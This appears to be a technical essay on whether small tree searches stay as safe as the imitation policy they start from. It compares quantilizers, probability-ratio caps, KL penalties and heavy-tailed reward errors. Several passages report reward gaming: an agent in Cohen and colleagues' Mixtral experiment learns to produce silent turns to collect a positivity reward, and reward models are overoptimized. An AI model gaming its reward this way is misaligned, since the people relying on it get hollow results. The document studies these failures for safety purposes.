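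Search more easily corrects errors that a short look ahead exposes. When KataGo played without search, an earlier opponent won 99.9% of games by getting the policy network to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. When KataGo searched with only 8 visits, this opponent won 15%. The search gave much less protection when the opponent simulated that search exactly instead of assuming that KataGo played from its policy network, and the opponent then won 88%.

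KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then lost all 50 of its games against a new network with 32 visits. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000 visits.

KataGo uses PUCT, so the results apply directly to tree search. They do not show how often a search finds such errors by itself, because the opponent used about 14% as much computation to look for them as KataGo used in training. Search did not cause the failures, since KataGo lost every game without it. In this case the prior and the value estimates shared a weakness, so staying close to the prior did not protect KataGo.

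### When the prior steers the search away from errors

A prior can protect against wrong values if it is low wherever the values are unreliable. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this with 20 to 30 trained agents on each of three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that MuZero's learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences that were less likely under MuZero's policy.

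They then planned with the learned model and with the true one, testing each with MuZero's own prior and with a uniform prior. To isolate the model's effect, they replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. Under the uniform prior, search with the learned model did much worse than search with the true model in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Under MuZero's prior, given enough simulations, search with the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true model did. It never beat the prior in Breakout.

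In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the gap between the learned and the true model was larger without MuZero's prior. With the learned model, extra simulations did little to make up for the missing prior. In Breakout, the gap did not widen without the prior. He et al. also measured the errors along the simulated paths in Cart Pole early in training. The search with MuZero's prior had smaller errors than the search with a uniform prior and stayed closer to MuZero's prior in both total variation and prior-to-policy KL.

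This directly supports staying close to the prior as a safeguard, at least when the prior and the model learn from the same games. AlphaZero has the exact rules and so makes no errors of this kind, but its value network also learns from a limited range of play and may well have a similar weakness. The tasks provide less evidence about small searches, because Cart Pole has only two actions and Lunar Lander four, so even a short search has more simulations than actions.

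### When the prior is out of date

The same safeguard fails if the prior no longer fits the environment. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero on small mazes with two walls and then moved the openings in the walls. The search used the new layout, but the policy and value networks had been trained on the old one.

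When the two openings swapped sides, AlphaZero with PUCT performed poorly, and more simulations hardly helped. The prior kept directing the search to where the opening used to be, so staying close to it hurt performance. Dropping the prior helped in only some of the mazes, and results stayed far below the best method's because the value network was also out of date. In these mazes, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and receives no penalty. A simulated path of repeated bumps therefore loses value only through discounting, at 5% per step, and about half its value remains after 14 bumps.

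Tamassia and Böhmer's method, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes. It sets $c$ to zero, which removes the prior from the selection rule. It keeps the relevant part of the search tree from one move to the next, and it prevents a simulated path from returning to a square it has already visited. With all three changes, the agent found near-optimal routes in every maze, even with small budgets. The gain came mainly from the rule against revisiting squares, which made each simulation explore somewhere new. Without that rule, the agent's score on the swapped mazes was close to zero at every budget tested, and in a separate test, even a search tree of 512 nodes never got past the wall.

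The experiment covers a single agent in a deterministic 8×8 grid, and the search had a correct map. It still rules out a general claim that staying closer to the prior means fewer mistakes. The prior helped MuZero, whose weak point was its learned model, but the errors in this experiment were in the prior and the value estimates.

### A penalty that depends on the uncertainty

A single penalty weight applies equally to reliable and unreliable values. Oren and colleagues derive a rule that treats them differently. They start from an action's estimated advantage $\hat A(a)$, its estimated value minus the average under the prior, and make three assumptions:

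1. Each value estimate equals the true value plus an unbiased, normally distributed error, whose variance can differ from action to action.
2. Before the estimates come in, the true advantages have a mean of zero and a variance of $\tau^2$.
3. Policies with a small policy-to-prior KL are more plausible in advance, with a strength that $\beta$ sets.

Bayes' rule then shrinks each estimated advantage by a factor of $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma_a^2)$, where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the error in that advantage. After some approximations, the best policy is

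$$\pi'(a) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\,\hat A(a)\right)$$

This is the usual softmax, except that each action has its own penalty weight, $\beta(1+\sigma_a^2/\tau^2)$. The derivation assumes the KL penalty and uses the uncertainty only to set the penalty's strength.

In the two-move example, suppose $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 0.1$, and the usual move's value has a standard error of 0.02. If the rare move's value has the same standard error, its probability rises from 1% to 6.1%, close to the 6.9% of the ordinary softmax. If its standard error is 0.2, the probability rises to only 1.5%. Under the stated assumptions, this shrinkage largely removes the winner's curse because it allows for the luck in a high estimate. But it never reverses the sign of an advantage, so an overrated action still gains some probability relative to the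 average one.

Oren and colleagues first tested the rule on grid mazes with artificial errors that matched their assumptions. It beat all the alternatives, including rules that subtract a margin for uncertainty, and its lead grew with the size of the errors. When they added a bias to the errors, the lead was smaller and no longer grew much.

After training on 9x9 Go with 64 simulations per move, Gumbel AlphaZero with this rule was 108 Elo points stronger than the original agent, which corresponds to an expected score of about 65%. The rule used an error variance inversely proportional to each action's visits. When the network also predicted a value for every action, the lead grew to 277 points, or about 83%. Adding these predictions to the original agent made it weaker. This fits the idea that the predictions are useful but noisy, so they help only a rule that allows for the noise.

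A second comparison used the same networks for every method and varied the number of simulations in chess and 9x9 Go. With the per-action predictions, the new rule was the strongest method at every budget, and PUCT was usually the weakest. Without the predictions, the new rule matched or beat the ordinary Gumbel rule at most budgets but did worse at 8 and 24 simulations. Oren and colleagues had tuned the new rule's settings at 64 simulations, which may partly explain these results, but the benefit of the rule itself remains uncertain for the smallest searches.

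The rule also depends on a good measure of uncertainty. In 8,192 Go positions, the approximate errors of the per-action predictions were close to normal in the middle of the distribution but had heavier tails, and a search for the highest estimate is most likely to pick from the tails. Visit counts don't measure errors that many positions share well. In KataGo's ring positions, a move with thousands of visits would be treated as well understood, although the network could have made the same mistake on nearly every visit.

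## Whether a small search is as safe as imitation

The claim that a search with few simulations is about as safe as the policy it starts from depends on three premises:

1. The prior rarely does serious harm.
2. A search with few simulations stays close to the prior.
3. A policy that is close to the prior does at most a little more harm than the prior does.

The argument works only if "close" has the same meaning in both places. Total variation and the two KL divergences are poor measures of closeness here, because each can be small even when a very unlikely action becomes many times more likely. A cap on the factor by which any action's probability can grow limits harm, and some small searches have such a cap.

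### A kind of closeness that limits harm

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for agents whose goals leave out something that matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, and samples from it. With the prior $\pi_\theta$ as the trusted distribution and $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer plays a random action from the best tenth of what the prior would do.

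Each action that survives the cut becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. Write $K$ for $1/q$. For any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative, the new policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; K \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,h(a)$$

So expected harm is at most $K$ times the prior's. The proof assumes nothing about the values, so the bound holds even if they are wrong or completely unrelated to the harm. It also doesn't require anyone to specify what the harm is.

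In the two-move example, where the rare move has a prior of 0.01, a quantilizer with $K = 10$ plays the rare move 10% of the time. If that move's value of 0.6 is right, expected value rises from 0.501 to 0.51. The PUCT optimum would play it 51% of the time and gain about five times as much, but if the move is a disaster, the chance of playing it has risen from 1% under the prior to 51%.

Without further knowledge of the harm, no weaker condition gives the same guarantee. If a policy makes some action more than $K$ times as likely, and all the harm comes from that action, expected harm grows by a factor of more than $K$. Among all policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer has the highest estimated value, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* regards this optimality theorem as the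 important part of Taylor's paper, more so than the general idea of staying near a safe policy.

Other measures of closeness behave differently when the harmful action is very unlikely under the prior. The table gives the highest probability such an action can reach under a fixed limit on each measure.

| Prior of the action | Cap $K = 2$ | Total variation 0.1 | Prior-to-policy KL 0.1 | Policy-to-prior KL 0.1 |
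|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 11% | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 10% | 9.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002% | 10% | 9.5% | 1.2% |

(The limits are not equally strict, so only the change down each column matters.)

Under the cap, an action that is a hundred times rarer in the prior stays a hundred times rarer. Under total variation and the prior-to-policy KL (the divergence in PUCT's objective), the limits on an action's probability soon level off as the action gets rarer, at 10% and $1 - e^{-0.1}$ (9.5%) respectively. The limit under the policy-to-prior KL depends on rarity only logarithmically, so going from one in ten thousand to one in a million only about halves the limit.

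Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, also prove that if a program maximizes value within a total variation limit, only the highest-value actions gain probability, even if the reference policy perfectly copies the people it imitates. They prefer the policy-to-prior KL to total variation because any outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible as long as the KL is finite. A cap on the probability ratio also keeps such outcomes impossible.

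The best defense of relying on total variation is that harms are often limited in size. If no action can do more than $H$ units of damage, expected harm rises by at most $H$ times the total variation. This bound is good enough when $H$ is small, but if an action could cause a catastrophe, a total variation of 0.1 allows a 10% chance of it.

The search may also be safe because harmful actions usually score badly, so it will avoid them. This is mostly true in chess, where a disastrous move loses the game. But that safety comes from good values, and closeness to the prior adds little. Where the values miss the harm, safety has to come from closeness to the prior, and only the cap gives a guarantee.

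The cap applies only to gross damage. *when to use quantilization*, another LessWrong post, notes that Taylor's setting suits actions that can turn out much worse than expected but not much better. Suppose the prior alternates between an action with an unintended benefit of 100 and one with an unintended damage of 100, so that it does no harm on balance. With $K = 2$, a program may always take the damaging action. Average gross damage then only doubles, from 50 to 100, which is within the guarantee, but the offsetting benefit is gone.

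### Choosing among sampled actions

A program that draws $K$ actions from the prior, with repeats allowed, and then plays one of them has a cap of $K$. To play action $a$, the program must have drawn it at least once. Each draw produces $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$, so

$$\Pr(\text{play } a) \;\le\; 1 - \big(1 - \pi_\theta(a)\big)^K \;\le\; K\,\pi_\theta(a)$$

The rule that chooses among the drawn actions doesn't appear in the proof. It could be a long tree search or even an adversary.

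The comment on quantilizers recommends best-of-$N$ selection as a simple substitute with the same cap. Its actions are slightly worse on average. If no two actions tie, a quantilizer with $K = 10$ plays on average at the 95th percentile of the prior's actions, while the best of ten samples averages about the 91st.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* introduces Sampled MuZero, a tree search that works this way. At every node, it draws $K$ actions from the policy network and runs PUCT on those alone. The purpose was to make search feasible, not safer, since a robot with 21 controls has far too many combined actions to list. In the robot tasks, Sampled MuZero used $K = 20$ and 50 simulations. Its cap at the root is therefore 20, and would still be 20 with 50,000 simulations, because more simulations only change the choice among the same candidates.

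The cap seems to reduce performance only slightly. On 19x19 Go, with 362 possible moves, an agent with $K = 50$ performed nearly as well as one that considered every move. On Ms. Pacman, with 18 actions, $K = 2$ was too few to learn efficiently, but $K = 3$ soon approached the performance of the full search. The Go and Ms. Pacman results each come from a single training run. On a running task with a simulated humanoid, with six runs per setting, three samples were enough to learn a good policy, and using more than ten brought no visible improvement.

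However, the cap depends on the distribution the program samples from. Sampled MuZero can flatten the policy with a temperature before sampling, and it mixes in random noise at the root. If the prior gives two actions probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.000001, a temperature of 2 raises the rare one to about 0.001 before the first draw. With twenty draws, the cap for that action is then 2% instead of 0.002%. Noise can also raise the cap for rare moves. If a quarter of the distribution is noise that is uniform on average over 362 moves, every move has an average probability of at least about 0.0007, however unlike human play it is.

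The cap also applies to an average over many searches. An action with a one-in-a-million probability appears among 20 samples about once in 50,000 decisions. If the network overestimates its value when it appears, the program may play it with near certainty.

### Drawing without repeats loses the cap

Gumbel MuZero also samples its candidates from the prior but never draws the same action twice, and this removes the protection. Take three actions with priors of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, and let the program draw two different ones. Nearly always it draws the common action first. The second draw must then be one of the rare actions, and each is equally likely. A given rare action is a candidate with probability

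$$0.005 + 0.99 \cdot \frac{0.005}{0.01} + 0.005 \cdot \frac{0.005}{0.995} \;\approx\; 0.50$$

If the network badly overrates that action, the program can play it half the time, 100 times as often as the prior would. If the prior is one in a million, the program can play it 500,000 times as often. In the original example, two draws with repeats allowed would include the action only 1% of the time.

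Gumbel MuZero's rule for the final choice does restore a limit. It can choose an action only if the action's noisy prior score, plus the largest possible value bonus, beats the noisy score of the action that the prior alone would have played. If the bonus can range over $S$, the probability of choosing an action is at most $e^S$ times its prior probability. With one visit per action and the value scales described earlier, this multiplier is about 164 on Atari. For Go and chess it is about $10^{22}$, which is too large to offer any protection.

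So two programs can each use two simulations and sample from the same prior, yet one at most doubles the probability of a rare action while the other multiplies it by half a million.

### The cap that PUCT gets from untried actions

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* derives an optimum for PUCT that has a lower bound on each action's probability but no useful upper bound. An actual PUCT search with few simulations is more conservative, because it never tries actions whose prior is below the first-visit threshold. If untried actions start at the lowest possible value, as in MuZero's board games, this restriction gives a provable upper bound.

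Suppose the search tries action $a$ for the first time after $M$ visits. At that moment $a$ has the highest score. No other action $b$ has a lower value than the one $a$ starts with, so $a$ must win on its exploration bonus, which means

$$\pi_\theta(a) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{1 + n(b)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 + n(b) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

Adding up the second form over all actions gives $|A| + M$ on the left and $1/\pi_\theta(a)$ on the right. In a search of $N$ simulations, $M$ is at most $N-1$. Every action that receives a visit therefore has

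$$\pi_\theta(a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|A| + N - 1}$$

(The first visit is a tie, and the result assumes that it goes to the most likely action.) Since no probability exceeds one, no action becomes more than $|A| + N - 1$ times as likely as under the prior. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, 50 simulations give a limit of 84. If one move has a prior of 0.9, the inequality for that move alone gives a tighter limit of $N/0.9$, or about 56. Both limits leave out the value gap between tried and untried moves, which usually makes the real limit lower.

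This result is the best support for the premise that small searches stay close to the prior. It holds whether the values are right or wrong, and at any acting temperature, because an action with no visits always has probability zero. The cap grows with $N$, so in this respect fewer simulations are safer. Moves to which the prior gives almost no probability are never played, however high their value estimates would have been.

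An action just above the threshold has much less protection. Suppose the prior does harm in only one position out of a thousand, where it plays a harmful move 2% of the time. Its overall rate of harm is then 0.002%. A search of 50 simulations might barely reach that move, but a longer search can give it nearly all the visits. If the program then plays the most visited move, the overall rate rises to 0.1%.

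The proof also fails if any tried move has a lower value than the untried ones. This can happen when untried moves are initially valued as draws and the side to move is losing, or when they are initially given the average value of the tried moves, as in the experiments of Jacob and colleagues. Root noise changes the prior before the search begins. Programmers commonly choose these settings for playing strength, so a routine update can remove a PUCT program's cap.

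| How the program picks an action | Most by which an action's probability can grow |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with the best $1/K$ of the prior | $K$ |
| Any choice among $K$ draws with repeats | $K$ |
| Choice among distinct draws | no cap from the sampling; $e^S$ in Gumbel MuZero |
| PUCT, untried actions at the lowest value, no noise | $\lvert A\rvert + N - 1$ |
| PUCT's exact optimum with a value for every action | 1/prior |

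### Caps multiply over a sequence of actions

These caps apply to a single decision, and they multiply over a sequence. If each action becomes at most $K$ times as likely, a sequence of $T$ actions can become up to $K^T$ times as likely. With $K = 2$ and $T = 40$, this is about $10^{12}$.

The worst case can arise from ordinary moves alone. Suppose a program makes 40 choices between two ordinary options, and the prior gives each option a probability of one half. Any particular sequence of choices then has a prior probability of about one in a trillion, but a program with a cap of 2 can follow the same sequence every time. If that sequence ends somewhere harmful, sampling from the prior would almost never have led there.

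A program can also do harm by dropping a precaution. Suppose the prior gives a 2% probability to checking a pressure gauge at each step. In 13% of 100-step runs, a program that samples from the prior never checks the gauge. A short search may never try such an unlikely action. If it omits the check at every step, the other actions become only 1.02 times as likely at each step, but the gauge goes unchecked in every run, 7.5 times as often as when sampling from the prior.

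A defender can answer that most serious harm comes from one irreversible action, not from a long series of ordinary ones. This answer helps if we strengthen the first premise so that the prior's chance of a harmful action is at most $p$ in every state. A capped search then has a chance of at most $Kp$ in every state, and at most $TKp$ over $T$ steps. With $K = 2$, $T = 40$ and $p$ of one in a million, the total is at most 0.008%, and a factor of 80 replaces the earlier factor of $10^{12}$. But the stronger premise also covers states that the prior would hardly ever enter, and evidence about the prior's behavior comes from the states it does enter.

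Another option is to cap the whole sequence. A total cap of 100, spread evenly over 40 moves, allows a factor of only 1.12 per move. The program could instead search on six moves with a cap of 2 each, for a total of 64, and follow the prior on the other 34. If it can write out complete plans, it can draw 20 from the prior and carry out the best, which gives a cap of 20 on the entire plan. All three options give up most of the benefit of searching at every move.

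Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works out a more systematic solution for finite Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. All the agent knows about the penalty is that a reference policy incurs at most one unit of it on average. The "quantilal" policy maximizes the worst-case value of the reward minus $\eta$ times the penalty, where $\eta$ is a fixed weight.

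The worst penalty is concentrated in the state whose share of the agent's time has grown the most. If $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $\sigma$ is the reference policy, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \;\; \sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

This measure is also a probability ratio, but it compares how often the agent visits each state rather than how often it chooses each action. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state and a new policy spends 5% there. If the whole penalty were in that state, at 100 units, the average penalty would be 1 unit for the reference and 5 for the new policy. With $\eta = 0.1$, and if no other state's share has grown by a larger factor, the new policy must earn at least 0.4 more reward than the reference to be worthwhile.

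In the example with 40 ordinary choices, this objective would detect the problem, provided the harmful outcome is a separate state. When rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomize, unlike an optimal policy. Kosoy shows that an algorithm can compute such a policy exactly in polynomial time. The algorithm needs the full list of states, the transition probabilities and the reference policy, so it doesn't carry over directly to chess or to a learned model.

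### Retraining moves the reference point

A cap also compounds when a program trains its policy on the results of its own searches. Like MuZero, Sampled MuZero does this, so each search draws its candidates from the retrained network. After $r$ rounds, the cap relative to the original policy is $K^r$.

Suppose an action starts with a prior of one in a million, the search always plays it when it is among three draws, and the network learns the result exactly. Its probability of not being played is then cubed in each round, so after $r$ rounds the action has probability

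$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3^r}$$

This is about 41% after 12 rounds and 80% after 13. At no point does any search exceed its cap of 3.

Training from scratch depends on this drift. Sampled MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with three samples per search because thousands of small steps moved its policy far from the initial one. The same drift is undesirable when the initial policy imitates trusted people and the value network has a persistent error. Neural networks also generalize, so training on one set of states can raise an action's probability in states where no search has tried it.

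A defender of small searches would freeze the imitation policy and use search only when acting, so that the caps stay relative to the original policy. If the program must keep learning, it can draw its candidates from the frozen copy and train only the value network. Either choice gives up improving the policy, which was the main benefit of search in earlier experiments.

### Whether a learned prior is safe to begin with

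A search's expected harm is at most the cap times the prior's expected harm, so this bound depends on the estimate of the prior's harm. A record long enough to show that imitation is safe can therefore be too short to show that a search is. If a policy makes 10,000 decisions without serious harm, its true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The search's rate could then be as high as 0.6% per decision with a cap of 20, and 2.5% with PUCT's cap of 84.

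The prior also differs from the people it imitates. A policy network learns by giving high probability to what people did, which corresponds to a small KL from the people to the network. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy close to the network can still be far from the people. Suppose the KL from the people to the network is small, but the network gives a probability of 0.1% to an action people never take. If a new policy is identical to the network, the KL from the new policy to the people is infinite.

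Their main theorem is about situations unlike anything in the training data. It considers an idealized imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the demonstrators' behavior and halves a program's initial weight for every extra bit of length. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well, and choose an event that has never happened so far.
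2. Modify the program so that it behaves as before until the event and from then on does whatever maximizes some reward.
3. Before the event, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the modification takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the modified version keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, even if the demonstrators would never act like that.

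A policy that switches to maximizing reward after the event then has a total KL from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits, however long it runs. More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the remaining new ones take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

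The theorem also applies to caps on probability ratios, since the switch makes no sequence of actions more than $2^\Delta$ times as likely. How much this matters for a small search depends on $\Delta$, which nobody knows for a real network. If the modification took 100 bytes of code, $\Delta$ would be 800 bits. A cap of 84 on a single decision would then leave the switch extremely unlikely. But a factor of 84 is 6.4 bits, so in the worst case 125 consecutive decisions could add up to the full 800.

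Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Their agent played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral served as both the agent's starting policy and the student. The reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They built the agent's network so that its policy-to-prior KL could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) over a 256-token conversation.

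The agents learned to say nothing. An empty answer from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once a few turns are empty, Mixtral assigns a higher probability to further empty turns. The agent uses most of its KL budget at the start, and staying silent afterwards adds almost no KL. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty turns did not fall, and for the 20-nat agents it rose. A low KL per token is therefore a poor measure of how far a long conversation has drifted.

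A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from real people than from the model of them. A search that chooses among 20 samples can use up to 3 nats per decision, so four decisions could exhaust the same budget.

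This is good evidence that a penalty for diverging from an imitator can fail to prevent simple behavior that people would not show. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behavior, because silence is an easy pattern for a language model to continue and the experiment did not test whether highly rewarded policies are simple in general. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no one can build, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The best defense of small searches is that a single decision with a small cap, in a familiar kind of state, is far from the conditions of the theorem.

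Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, which holds with high probability under their assumptions, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A cap of $K$ relative to this imitator is therefore also a cap of $K$ relative to the demonstrators.

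The requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. However, nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of networks as a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe could happen, because the networks may all miss the same explanation of the data.

### Rare harms of unlimited size

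A prior that rarely does harm can still have a high expected harm if the rare harms are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the corresponding problem for rewards. It treats the reward that a program optimizes as true quality plus an error, and examines what happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

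In that case a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small policy-to-prior KL, while its true quality is no better than the prior's. Suppose the prior's chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average reward, at a KL of 0.013. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-6}$ also adds more than 1, at a KL of about 0.00003. The KL falls further if the policy favors even rarer and more extreme outcomes.

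The result about rewards also applies to harms, because the proof works for any heavy-tailed quantity. If harms are heavy-tailed under the prior, a tiny KL divergence from the policy to the prior does not bound expected harm. A cap on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the prior's does bound it, because it rules out policies like the two in the example, which make the extreme outcomes a million and a trillion times as likely as the prior does.

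AlphaZero's values lie in a fixed range, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the runaway they describe. But it doesn't limit the harm an agent can do. In their example of an agent that trades stocks, financial returns have heavy tails, and an agent with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when the error has light tails and is independent of true quality. In that case, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. In their tests on two open reward models, the scores looked light-tailed overall, though one set of random inputs was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models overrates. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward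 by only about 0.02.

The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is harder to defend than the assumption that they have light tails. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which true quality follows a normal distribution and the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but errors occur only for responses of middling quality. The highest-scoring responses are then middling ones whose errors raised their scores, so selecting for high scores gains nothing. They suspect that a dependence of this sort explains why true quality fell when OpenAI researchers optimized a reward model too hard. A value network in a tree search may well have errors of this kind, because it is less accurate after unfamiliar moves.
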